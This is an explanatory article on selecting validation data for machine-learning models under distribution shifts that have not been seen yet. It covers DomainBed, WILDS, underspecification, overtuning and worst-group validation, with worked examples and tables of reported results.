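# Choosing validation data for distribution shifts that have not been seen yet

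## What a validation set decides, and why an unknown future makes it hard

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Developers usually divide these examples into three parts. They train several versions of the model on the training data. They then compare the versions on the validation data, which none of them has learned from, and keep the one that does best. They use the test data only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new cases.

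This works if the new cases resemble the old ones, but often they don't. A hospital may replace its scanners, or forgers may switch to an image generator that didn't exist when the developers trained their detector. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The deployment shift is the one that occurs in real use. In an experiment, a hidden test set with its own shift represents it. Developers can't validate on data that don't exist yet, so they build or collect a proxy shift, a stand-in for the unknown deployment shift, and validate on that.

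### What developers use validation data for

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, but developers have to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or the size of each correction during training. In an example from the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, the hyperparameter is the degree of a polynomial curve fitted to points. Error on the training points keeps falling as the degree rises to nine, because a more flexible curve can pass closer to them. Error on held-out points is lowest at degree five, so a developer would choose that degree.

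Developers also choose among checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different moments of its training. Early stopping automates this choice by ending training once the validation score stops improving, so it is also a form of model selection. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) turned off early stopping when they compared validation with other ways of choosing models, because it would have given validation scores a second way to affect the result.

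Validation data is used not only to choose among models but also to set the operating threshold, the score above which a detector raises an alarm. A developer might set it so that 1% of genuine validation images cause a false alarm. If genuine images from a new phone all score somewhat higher than the old ones, the threshold may be too low and cause many more false alarms, even if the detector still scores every forgery above every genuine image. More validation data of the old kind won't fix that. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which studies models that abstain when they are unsure, distinguishes between the error from estimating a threshold on too few examples and the error caused by a shift.

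The remaining use of a validation set is to forecast the deployment score. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) does this with labelled validation data and unlabelled deployment data. If a model is right on 90% of the validation images, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If 70% of the deployment images exceed the same level, the forecast is 70% accuracy. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) forecasts a model's error in a harder case, where past decisions also determined whose outcomes were recorded.

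A validation set can predict a model's future error poorly and still be good for choosing between models. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) point out in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* that tuning uses validation error mainly to rank candidates, so its absolute value doesn't matter.

### Where the data can come from

Many datasets fall into domains, groups of data with a common origin such as one hospital, one camera location or one drawing style. That gives developers some of their options, which are roughly these:

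- They can hold out a random part of the training data and choose models on data of the same kind, which is in-distribution validation.
- They can keep one known domain out of training and choose models by their score on it, which is leave-one-domain-out validation.
- They can make an artificial shift by blurring, recolouring or otherwise altering the data they have.
- They can train on records up to some date and validate on a later period.
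- They can split the data so that validation examples differ from training examples about as much as they expect future inputs to.
- They can pay for a few labels from deployment itself, and methods such as the one in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) aim to spend those labels where they best separate the candidates.

Shifted validation means choosing models on data that differ from both the training data and the test data. Data from a held-out domain or with artificial blur normally qualify. Data from a later period also qualify if the world keeps changing after that period.

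### When a shift harms the choice

The selection rule is to choose the candidate with the lowest loss (average error) on the validation data, or the highest score if the measure is one such as accuracy. Nagarsekar and colleagues observe that the rule stays useful under shift only if validation ranks the candidates in approximately the same order as deployment would. Deployment can be much harder than validation without changing that order.

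Take four models with these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | In distribution | Proxy shift | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 93 | 78 | 66 |
| C | 90 | 74 | 72 |
| D | 88 | 66 | 64 |

All four do much worse in deployment, but A loses 35 points and C only 18. If all four had lost the same 25 points, A would still lead, and in-distribution validation would have picked the best model.

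Selection regret is the deployment score of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the developer chose. A developer who validates on in-distribution data chooses A and has a regret of 72 − 60 = 12 points, while one who validates on the proxy chooses B and has a regret of 72 − 66 = 6 points.

Oracle selection means choosing with labelled data from the test distribution, which here leads to C. It gives an upper reference point, but a developer facing an unknown shift has no such data. The gap closed is the share of the difference between in-distribution and oracle selection that a validation method recovers. For the proxy, it is (66 − 60) / (72 − 60), or one half. Researchers sometimes use oracle selection by accident or without saying so, when they pick a model or checkpoint by looking at the test data and then report its score on those data. Such a score is a target-selected result,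 and the developer could not count on matching it.

Rank transfer is how closely the ranking of candidate models in validation matches their ranking in deployment. The usual measure is the Spearman rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. In-distribution validation ranks the models A, B, C, D and deployment ranks them C, B, D, A, so the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is −0.4. For the proxy, they add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.6.

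Rank transfer and regret don't always agree. A different proxy that ranked the models C, A, D, B would have a correlation of only 0.2 but zero regret, because it ranks the best model first and only the top-ranked model gets deployed.

The size of a model's drop in accuracy is also a poor guide. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) describes two hypothetical models, one that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. One can reasonably call the first model more robust, but the second is still the better one to deploy.

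Accuracy can fall sharply on new data while the ranking of models stays nearly the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, but their ranking hardly changed. A model's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 percentage points.

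*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings are the main result that carries over from a benchmark to other settings. Part of its evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, on which well-known model designs rank in the same order as on ImageNet. The essay also says that this stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes clear that the researchers trained the designs from scratch on ImageNot, so the result is good evidence about which design to use but weaker evidence about which trained model will perform well under a shift it never trained for.

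Elsewhere, the ranking of models by in-distribution accuracy does not hold under shift. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* cites cases in which accuracy under shift is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with in-distribution accuracy, and Nagarsekar and colleagues measured rank transfer near zero on two protein tasks.

### Models that tie on validation

Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate that depends on how easily the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. The growth rate can be estimated from early case counts, but these two factors can't be estimated separately, so many pairs of values fit the data equally well. Their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce underspecification. A training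 procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. All 50 scored about 75.9% on the ordinary validation images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, and a copy's ordinary score was of little use in predicting how well it would do.

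The same happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. D'Amour and colleagues compared two copies, again identical except for the seed. The copies' predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease about equally well on the four camera types in the training data. On a fifth camera type, the two copies differed markedly.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the training data. Dermatologists sometimes draw ink marks around lesions they suspect, and a model can learn to look for the ink. Any model that does as well as possible on such data will use the ink, so maximizing in-distribution accuracy conflicts with good behaviour in deployment. Under underspecification, the two need not conflict. A good candidate may already be in the pool, but in-distribution validation cannot identify it because the other candidates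 score equally well, and this is the best reason to try shifted validation.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that scores on different kinds of image corruption correlated only weakly with one another. In a language task, they compared 100 models that nearly tied on ordinary test data. Correlations between the models' scores on different stress tests (evaluations that each probe a particular weakness) were mostly small, except where two tests probed the same weakness. So a developer can use a proxy shift to choose among models that tie on ordinary data and still learn little about how they will perform under a different shift.

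This is probably compatible with the stable order that Recht and colleagues found. Their ImageNet models ranged from 24% to 72% accuracy on the new images, and only a severe shift would reorder models that far apart. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly equal accuracy before the shift. Developers near the end of tuning are usually choosing among models that are nearly tied, so their position is closer to the one D'Amour and colleagues describe.

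### No validation set suits every shift

Suppose one model copes better with dark photographs and another with blurred ones. The right choice depends on which kind will be more common in deployment. Today's validation data are the same either way, so no score on them can show which model to choose. Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems. They show that no method beats the rest when performance is averaged over everything that could happen, or when it is judged by the worst case.

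Unlabelled deployment inputs may not be enough to reveal a model's error rate. Suppose a clinic starts to receive more patients with a cough. If they come because a nearby chest clinic has closed, a cough may carry the same risk of disease as before. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but what each input implies about the answer doesn't. If instead the disease is spreading, a larger share of patients are ill and a cough is a stronger sign of disease. This is label shift, in which the mix of answers changes but ill patients look the same as before. The unlabelled records can be identical in both cases, even though a diagnostic model's error rate differs. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They acknowledge that this includes their own method.

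The problem can become quite tractable under the right assumption, such as covariate shift. Developers can then weight each validation example by how much more common similar inputs are in deployment than in training. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this technique, importance-weighted cross-validation, which gives an estimate of deployment error that becomes unbiased as the data grow. But the technique requires some knowledge of the deployment inputs, which a developer facing an unknown shift doesn't have.

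Detectors of unfamiliar inputs face a similar limit. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that, if the possible inputs are varied enough, no single guarantee can cover all of them.

Every choice of validation set therefore relies on an assumption about which shifts are plausible. Someone who validates on blurred photographs assumes that whatever helps a model with blur will also help it with the shift that actually arrives. Someone who uses a random split assumes that the models will rank in the same order in the future as they do now. According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), such assumptions are hard to choose because strong ones tend to be false in real problems and weak ones give no practical help.

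### Using the same validation set too often

Overfitting, which means learning the accidents of a particular sample, can happen when selecting a model as well as when training one. Suppose two models are equally good, and their measured errors are independent and each as likely to fall below the true value as above it. The smaller measurement will fall below the true value 75% of the time, and the effect grows with hundreds of candidates. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech use a similar example to show that the selected model's validation score is too optimistic, and that a test set becomes a validation set as soon as it influences a choice.

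An optimistic score harms the choice of model only when it leads tuning to discard a better model for one that got lucky. Schneider and colleagues call this overtuning and looked for it in the records of seven large tuning studies. Among runs where tuning had achieved a real improvement at some point, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a model worse than the first configuration tried. The results varied a lot between studies, and in two of them more than half the runs showed some overtuning.

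Other evidence is more reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions against the same public holdout data, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues reached a similar view of ImageNet, because the newer models' lead over older ones grew slightly on fresh images. The newer models should have lost that lead if a decade of tuning had produced gains only on the original test images.

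Most of this evidence comes from test data of the same kind as the validation data, or from a careful imitation of it. A shifted validation set adds the risk of overfitting to the shift itself. If a developer tries 200 configurations on one collection of blurred photographs, the winning model may fit quirks of those photographs, which more photographs with the same blur would correct. It may also fit the blur, which more blurred photographs would not reveal, because the model really is better on them. Only a different shift can show whether the gain carries over, and the developer has to keep that shift out of the tuning, because after a few rounds of adjustment it becomes another validation set.

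## Holding out a known domain: the DomainBed experiments

Developers with data from several domains can keep one of them out of training as a proxy shift. This imitates domain generalization, where a model learns from several domains and must then work on another from which the developers have no data, not even unlabelled data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ways of choosing models for this task. They had found that researchers tuned their algorithms in different ways and that some published papers didn't describe the tuning, so readers couldn't rule out that it had been done on the test data. An apparent advance might come from the tuning rather than the algorithm. They built DomainBed, a software testbed that gives every algorithm the same data, the same amount of tuning and the same selection rules. The first version of the paper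 covered nine algorithms and 45,900 trained networks. The conference version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks, and its averages differ slightly.

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Two are artificial variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by six angles, and Colored MNIST changes how a digit's colour relates to its label. PACS has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four older photo collections, Office-Home shows everyday objects in four styles, and Terra Incognita has wild animals photographed at four camera locations. DomainNet is by far the largest, with 586,575 images in six styles.

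Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn as the test domain. For every algorithm and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They used 80% of each domain for training or final scoring and the other 20% for model selection. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include variation from the random search. Except on the two digit datasets, every model started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

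The simplest of the fourteen algorithms is empirical risk minimization, which pools the training domains and minimizes the average error. The others add something meant to help with new domains. CORAL, for example, trains the network to give images from different domains representations with similar averages and correlations.

### Three rules for choosing a model

Suppose sketches are the hidden domain in PACS. Under training-domain validation, developers set aside a fifth of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, train the candidate models on the rest, and keep the model that is most accurate on the pooled validation images. This is in-distribution validation with several domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say it assumes that the training and test distributions are similar, although it would be enough for the candidates to rank similarly on both.

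Leave-one-domain-out validation takes more work. For each combination of hyperparameters, developers train three models, each on two of the three known domains (photographs, paintings and cartoons), and score each model on the domain it wasn't trained on. They average the three scores, choose the combination with the highest average and use it to train a new model on all three domains. The assumption is that known and future domains are like draws from one larger population of domains, so average success on the known ones predicts success on the next.

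The third rule, oracle selection, chooses the model by its accuracy on labelled sketches. Access to the sketches has to be limited, because otherwise one could train on them. DomainBed allows one query per combination of hyperparameters, 20 in all. Each query must use the final checkpoint, so nobody can use the test domain to decide when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried limiting the number of test images, but the results then varied too much. The limit on queries can make the oracle score slightly too low, because an earlier, unchecked checkpoint may have been better.

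### What each rule achieved

These are the 2021 test accuracies, in percent. All rows but the last are for plain training.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
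| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Average, plain training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| Average, CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Averaged over the datasets, leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation for all fourteen algorithms. For plain training, average accuracy was 66.6% with training-domain validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation, and 68.7% with the oracle. The fraction of the gap closed is therefore (63.2 − 66.6) / (68.7 − 66.6), or about −1.6. Switching from training-domain to leave-one-domain-out validation lost 3.4 points, more than the 2.1 points the oracle would have gained.

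The oracle's average advantage comes almost entirely from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. On Rotated MNIST, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the three rules end within a point of one another, so a better choice of model would have gained very little. Colored MNIST alone accounts for more than 60% of the accuracy lost under leave-one-domain-out validation, and without it the average deficit for plain training shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.5.

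Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's best-known conclusion from DomainBed is that no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point under any selection rule. That holds for training-domain validation and for the oracle, but in their own averages CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. None of the leads was statistically significant. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 gained 3.7 points.

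### Why imitating the task did not help

Leave-one-domain-out validation tests a model on a domain it wasn't trained on, which is what the model will face in use, yet the method performed poorly. On Colored MNIST, this is probably because the validation domain was easier or harder than the test domain. The dataset has two labels and three domains. In two of the domains, a digit's colour usually agrees with its label, and in the third the relation is reversed.

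If one of the two agreeing domains is the hidden test, developers have one agreeing and one reversed domain to work with. They train on each and score on the other, where any candidate that has learned to use colour gets most answers wrong. A candidate that has learned almost nothing scores better because it is right half the time, even though colour would have helped on the hidden domain. If the reversed domain is the hidden test, the two known domains agree, so holding one of them out does not reveal the reversal. The score of 36.7% fits this account because it is the average of 50% on each agreeing domain and 10% on the reversed one, where a model that relies on colour gets about 10%.

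The procedure also has weaknesses on ordinary images. Holding out a whole domain weakens training, because the models used to judge each combination of hyperparameters see less variety than the final model will. The score also applies only to the hyperparameters, since the final model comes from a new training run that nobody validates on a shift. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained show how much such runs can differ. Finally, an average over three domains is a rough estimate, and accuracy on photographs, paintings and cartoons may be a poor predictor of accuracy on sketches.

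The Terra Incognita result is harder to explain, because camera locations do look like draws from one population. Leave-one-domain-out validation still did worse there for eleven of the fourteen algorithms. Chance may account for part of this, since the standard errors under that rule reach 3.6 points, but the result is still evidence against expecting the rule to work whenever its assumption sounds plausible.

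Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not conclude that training-domain validation is the right way to tune. Oracle selection did better with the same 20 combinations, so training-domain validation failed to select the better models available.

### Why they call an algorithm without a selection rule incomplete

Algorithms for domain generalization, like validation sets, rely on different assumptions about the coming shift, and those assumptions determine which models count as good. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that anyone who proposes an algorithm should also specify how to select a model with it. In the 2020 version of their paper, they also called choosing hyperparameters a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, because one could treat any of the model's parameters as a hyperparameter.

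Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain, which should lead it away from colour in Colored MNIST. With oracle selection, it reached 67.7% on this dataset, ten points above plain training. With training-domain validation, it reached 52.0%, half a point above plain training. The good settings were available both times, but training-domain validation didn't select them, presumably because a model that ignores colour is less accurate on data where colour is a useful clue. The ten-point advantage therefore holds only for someone who can select on the test domain.

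The algorithms may have finished so close together for a similar reason. Most of the alternatives to plain training have a setting, such as a penalty of zero, that makes them nearly the same as plain training. If in-distribution validation favours such settings, the fourteen algorithms become more alike than their descriptions suggest.

One could object that a good algorithm and a good selection rule need not come from the same people. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz partly allow for this by accepting an algorithm without a selection rule as a stepping stone. They suggest evaluating it with an oracle, provided that researchers label the result as oracle-selected ("target-selected" in the terms used earlier), limit access to the test domain and don't compare the result with baselines tuned without an oracle.

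Their review also mentions a different proxy, tuning on all the domains of a separate dataset. This avoids giving up a training domain, but it works only to the extent that the two datasets are related.

### Test information that leaks into the score

DomainBed became the standard protocol, but it didn't prevent every leak of test information. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined two that remained.

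The first is the starting network. ImageNet consists of labelled photographs, and several of the "unseen" test domains are also photographs of everyday things. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of using the ImageNet network. Developers train only its last layer in linear probing and the whole network in fine-tuning, which should do better if the network can learn something useful from the training domains. On Office-Home, linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, linear probing was level with fine-tuning when photographs were the test domain (97.7% against 97.4%) but far behind on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%), which look least like ImageNet. Yu and colleagues infer that much of the score on photographic domains comes from ImageNet and not from generalization between the training domains.

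They then repeated the Office-Home comparison using networks with self-supervised pretraining, meaning they had learned from ImageNet images without the labels. Linear probing no longer had an advantage. With one such network, fine-tuning scored 57.3% and linear probing scored 43.4%.

Whether this is a leak depends on the purpose. Knowledge from ImageNet helps a developer who wants a working product, and Yu and colleagues agree that such a developer should use the strongest pretrained network available. But that knowledge is a problem for research on selection and training methods, because a method that merely preserves the ImageNet features can look like one that generalizes.

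The other leak is an indirect form of oracle selection. Even under DomainBed's rules, researchers choose the range of hyperparameters to search, and they may have narrowed it after looking at test results. Yu and colleagues measured how much oracle selection could raise accuracy. They used DomainNet and NICO++, a dataset of photographs with six kinds of background or setting, such as grass, water and dim light. They trained on three domains, tested on the other three and subtracted the accuracy under in-distribution validation from the accuracy under oracle selection.

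With a separate oracle choice for each test domain, the difference ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points. When a single choice had to serve three test domains, the largest difference fell from 1.26 to 0.72 points and another fell from 0.49 to 0.10. A setting is less likely to suit three domains by chance than to suit one. These differences are small, in line with the DomainBed results for DomainNet. On some large datasets, even a perfect selection rule would gain a developer less than a point.

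Yu and colleagues propose that researchers start from self-supervised or untrained networks and test each trained model on several domains. They re-ranked ten algorithms under these conditions, still with in-distribution validation. Fishr, a recent method, fell from third to eighth with a self-supervised ResNet-50, while RSC rose from seventh to second. The new ranking correlated better with the ranking from networks trained from scratch (0.58) than the old one did (0.26).

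The changes in individual algorithms' ranks deserve less weight. Seven of the ten algorithms lie within 1.4 points of one another in the new ranking, so small chance differences can move an algorithm several places. One algorithm rose from tenth to fifth, but Yu and colleagues had also changed its search range because its training error would not fall with the old one.

### Selecting on the difference between domains

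If accuracy on the training domains is a poor guide, developers could also measure how differently a model represents the known domains, as Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) propose in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*. A network that turns photographs and cartoons of dogs into similar internal features may do the same with sketches of dogs.

Lyu and colleagues base their argument on a theorem about models whose classification error on the known domains stays within a set limit. The theorem concerns the smallest difference between known and unknown domains that any representation can achieve within that limit, measured on the model's internal features together with the labels. They prove that raising the limit never increases this smallest difference. They conclude that there is a trade-off between low error and a small difference between domains, so choosing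 purely by error can favour a model that separates the domains.

The proof is sound on this point but doesn't fully support the conclusion. A looser limit on error allows every representation that the stricter limit allowed, and perhaps others, so the smallest achievable difference can't grow, but it can stay the same. If T is flat, one representation achieves both minimum error and minimum difference, so the two goals don't conflict. The theorem also concerns the best representations that could exist, while a developer has to choose among a limited number of trained candidates. Because the unknown domain is unavailable, developers have to measure the difference between known domains instead, which is another proxy.

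In practice, Lyu and colleagues choose the model with the lowest value of

0.8 × classification loss + 0.2 × domain discrepancy,

where the discrepancy is a standard measure of how far apart the features from different domains lie. They first discard the models with the lowest 5% of validation losses and those in the worse half. They set the weight of 0.2 by judgement and report similar results between 0.1 and 0.3.

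Lyu and colleagues tested the rule with twelve algorithms in DomainBed. It beat training-domain validation for seven of them on PACS, eight on VLCS and nine on Colored MNIST, but these counts overstate the benefit. On PACS the average accuracy over the twelve algorithms fell from 84.4% to 84.0%, because the losses were larger than the gains. On VLCS it rose from 78.0% to 78.5%. On Colored MNIST they used only the reversed domain, where the average rose from 10.2% to 11.4% and the best result was 15.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the selected models were still relying on colour. They give no error bars for these results, and with differences this small the experiment can't establish that the rule works. At most it suggests that discrepancy provides some information that accuracy doesn't.

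### What newer benchmarks use

All of these results predate 2025, and the DomainBed figures come from networks that are small by current standards. Newer benchmarks mostly still use in-distribution validation, and their results give little reason to think that anyone has found a better general rule.

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models to study a different kind of shift, in which a model must recognize new combinations of attributes it has already seen. For example, a model that has seen yellow apples and green bananas must recognize a green apple. They chose models using a random 10% of the training data. Selection measures designed for unseen combinations did no better.

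That is only weak support for in-distribution validation. Almost every model in their experiments was perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy on new combinations fell as those combinations shared fewer attributes with the training examples. In-distribution scores so close to the maximum can hardly separate the candidates. The specialized measures still didn't do better, which suggests that they also missed whatever distinguishes the good models.

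In *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) applied the DomainBed approach to recognizing activities such as walking from wearable sensor data. Their benchmark has six datasets and sixteen algorithms, and covers shifts between people, sensor positions, datasets and periods of time. They trained 88,320 networks. They used training-domain validation, which they describe as the usual choice in their field, and an oracle, but not leave-one-domain-out validation.

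The oracle was ahead by nearly two points, about the same as in DomainBed, even though the data are unrelated to photographs. But the two oracles aren't quite comparable, because Lu and colleagues took the best result on the test data and reported that same result, so part of their gap may be luck. The order of the algorithms stayed mostly the same under both rules, with plain training moving from eleventh to eighth. Changing the type of network affected the order much more. An improved version of plain training came first with one type and fourteenth with the other.

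Some benchmarks avoid the choice of rule by supplying a shifted validation set, as WILDS does for several kinds of real-world data.

### When only the mix of groups changes

In a related case, developers know every group that will occur in deployment but not how common each will be. For example, a classifier may be trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds using photographs that mostly show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. If the rare combinations, waterbirds in front of land and landbirds in front of water, become common in deployment, a model that has learned to look at the background will fail.

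Let R_g be a model's error on group g and β_g that group's share of deployment. The deployment error is the sum of β_g × R_g. This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the largest R_g, and it equals the largest R_g if deployment consists entirely of the worst group. Developers who choose the model with the lowest worst-group error, a method called worst-group validation, therefore get the best guarantee over all possible mixes. It is one of the few methods for handling an unknown shift that come with a proof, but it assumes that no new group appears.

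Worst-group validation can also reduce overall accuracy in deployment. For example, if one model has errors of 2% on a common group and 30% on a rare one, and another has errors of 8% and 12%, worst-group validation selects the second. That is the better choice if the rare group makes up half of deployment, where the second model has an overall error of 10% and the first has 16%. But if the rare group makes up 5%, the second model has an error of 8.2% and the first only 3.4%.

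The method needs group labels in the validation data. For the birds, someone has to record the background of each photograph as well as the species, and the groups that matter most have the fewest examples. In one widely used bird dataset, the smallest group has 56 of 4,795 training images. Some algorithms are said to need no group labels because they train without them, but researchers have often used such labels to tune them. Yu and colleagues argue that this should count as oracle selection.

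Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured how much worst-group accuracy developers lose without these labels. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training with an oracle that used worst-group accuracy. Choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower than the oracle's on average. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires only the ordinary class labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

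The difference was greatest on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, where selecting models by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points and selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4. The dataset has unequal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, so a model can score well overall while neglecting the smaller class. Checking each class separately exposes this. Class labels should help less when a disadvantaged group cuts across the classes. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which an attribute of the person is misleadingly linked to the label, selecting by worst-class accuracy still lost 5.0 points. The average loss of 1.8 points is therefore encouraging but depends on which datasets are included.

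Yang and colleagues found that on some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and worst-case precision is that share where it is lowest. A developer who selects a diagnostic model purely for its worst-group accuracy may therefore get one that raises more false alarms.

The guarantee covers only the listed groups. On datasets whose test data contained groups missing from training, the algorithms in the benchmark did not improve on plain training. If a group is also missing from the validation data, the developer cannot measure performance on it and again has to choose a proxy.

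## Hospitals, camera traps and later dates: datasets with a shifted validation set

Leave-one-domain-out validation requires a lot of retraining, and nobody tests the final model on a shift. Developers with enough domains can avoid both problems by reserving some for validation from the start. They train each candidate once, score it on the reserved domains and deploy the one they select without retraining it, so they can use the score to choose checkpoints as well as hyperparameters. However, they can't train the model on the reserved data.

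### Reserved hospitals and cameras

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, uses this design for several real-world datasets. One of them, Camelyon17, contains small patches of microscope images of tissue, and a model has to identify the patches that contain tumour. The images come from five hospitals, which stain and scan tissue slightly differently. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data.

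iWildCam consists of photographs from camera traps, automatic cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A model has to choose among 182 classes, mostly species. The training, validation and test photographs come from different cameras, each with its own background, lighting and local wildlife. Elsewhere in WILDS, the validation data come from later years (FMoW, satellite images classified by land use), from other customers (Amazon, product reviews) or from other laboratory batches (RxRx1, images of cells).

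Using a shifted validation set again assumes that known and future domains are like draws from one larger population. A single hospital is a small sample of that population. If the fourth hospital's slides are darker than the training slides and the fifth's are paler, a model chosen because it handles dark stains well may have no advantage at the fifth. iWildCam is less exposed to this problem because its validation score averages over many cameras.

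A shifted validation set can help only where in-distribution validation picks the wrong model. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* reports the selection regret of in-distribution validation on five WILDS datasets. The candidate models were the checkpoints saved after each epoch of training with four different algorithms.

| Dataset | What changes | Candidates | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
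| iWildCam | Camera | 48 | 9.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 40 | 4.3 |
| FMoW | Year | 240 | 0.8 |
| RxRx1 | Laboratory batch | 72 | 0.1 |
| Amazon | Customer | 12 | 0.1 |

These figures are the most a shifted validation set could add. On Amazon and RxRx1, that is a tenth of a point, which hardly justifies taking customers or batches out of training. On iWildCam, it is almost ten points. The oracle also had its largest advantage in DomainBed on camera traps, so ordinary validation seems particularly unreliable for this kind of data. How much of the possible gain a developer gets depends on how closely the reserved cameras resemble the future ones.

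Regret can be low even when the shift is harmful, because all the candidates may do badly in deployment, including the best one. With only 12 candidates on Amazon, the differences between them may also have been small.

### When ordinary validation is enough

In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared many models under many shifts and found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also had higher accuracy under the shift. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often fell close to a straight line, a pattern they called accuracy on the line. The ImageNet retest by Recht and colleagues is an example. If the line slopes upwards and every model lies exactly on it, in-distribution validation ranks the models in the order of their accuracy under the shift.

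Real models scatter around the line, and the scatter matters most near the end of tuning. Suppose a model's deployment accuracy is 1.2 times its in-distribution accuracy minus 30 points, plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two models that are 10 points apart in distribution should be about 12 points apart in deployment, and the deviations will almost never reverse their order. If they are half a point apart in distribution, the expected difference in deployment is only 0.6 points, and the model that leads in distribution will do better in deployment only about 58% of the time.

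A strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance across many models therefore doesn't guarantee that in-distribution validation will select well from a particular pool. Miller and colleagues found a strong correlation on iWildCam and a weaker one on Camelyon17, yet among the 48 checkpoints above, selecting by in-distribution validation lost more on iWildCam.

Teney and colleagues showed in 2023 that in-distribution and shifted performance can be inversely correlated on real datasets, and argued that the choice of models in earlier surveys could have hidden this. When the correlation is inverse, the model with the best in-distribution validation score is among the worst on the shifted data.

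*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal et al., 2025) describes one way this can happen. It requires mislabelled training examples and nuisance features, which are details unrelated to the right answer. A flexible model can fit a wrong label only by using something peculiar to that example, such as a speckle in the background. This does little harm on data of the same kind, but it causes errors when a shift changes the background. More training data includes more wrong labels to fit, so in-distribution accuracy can rise while shifted accuracy falls.

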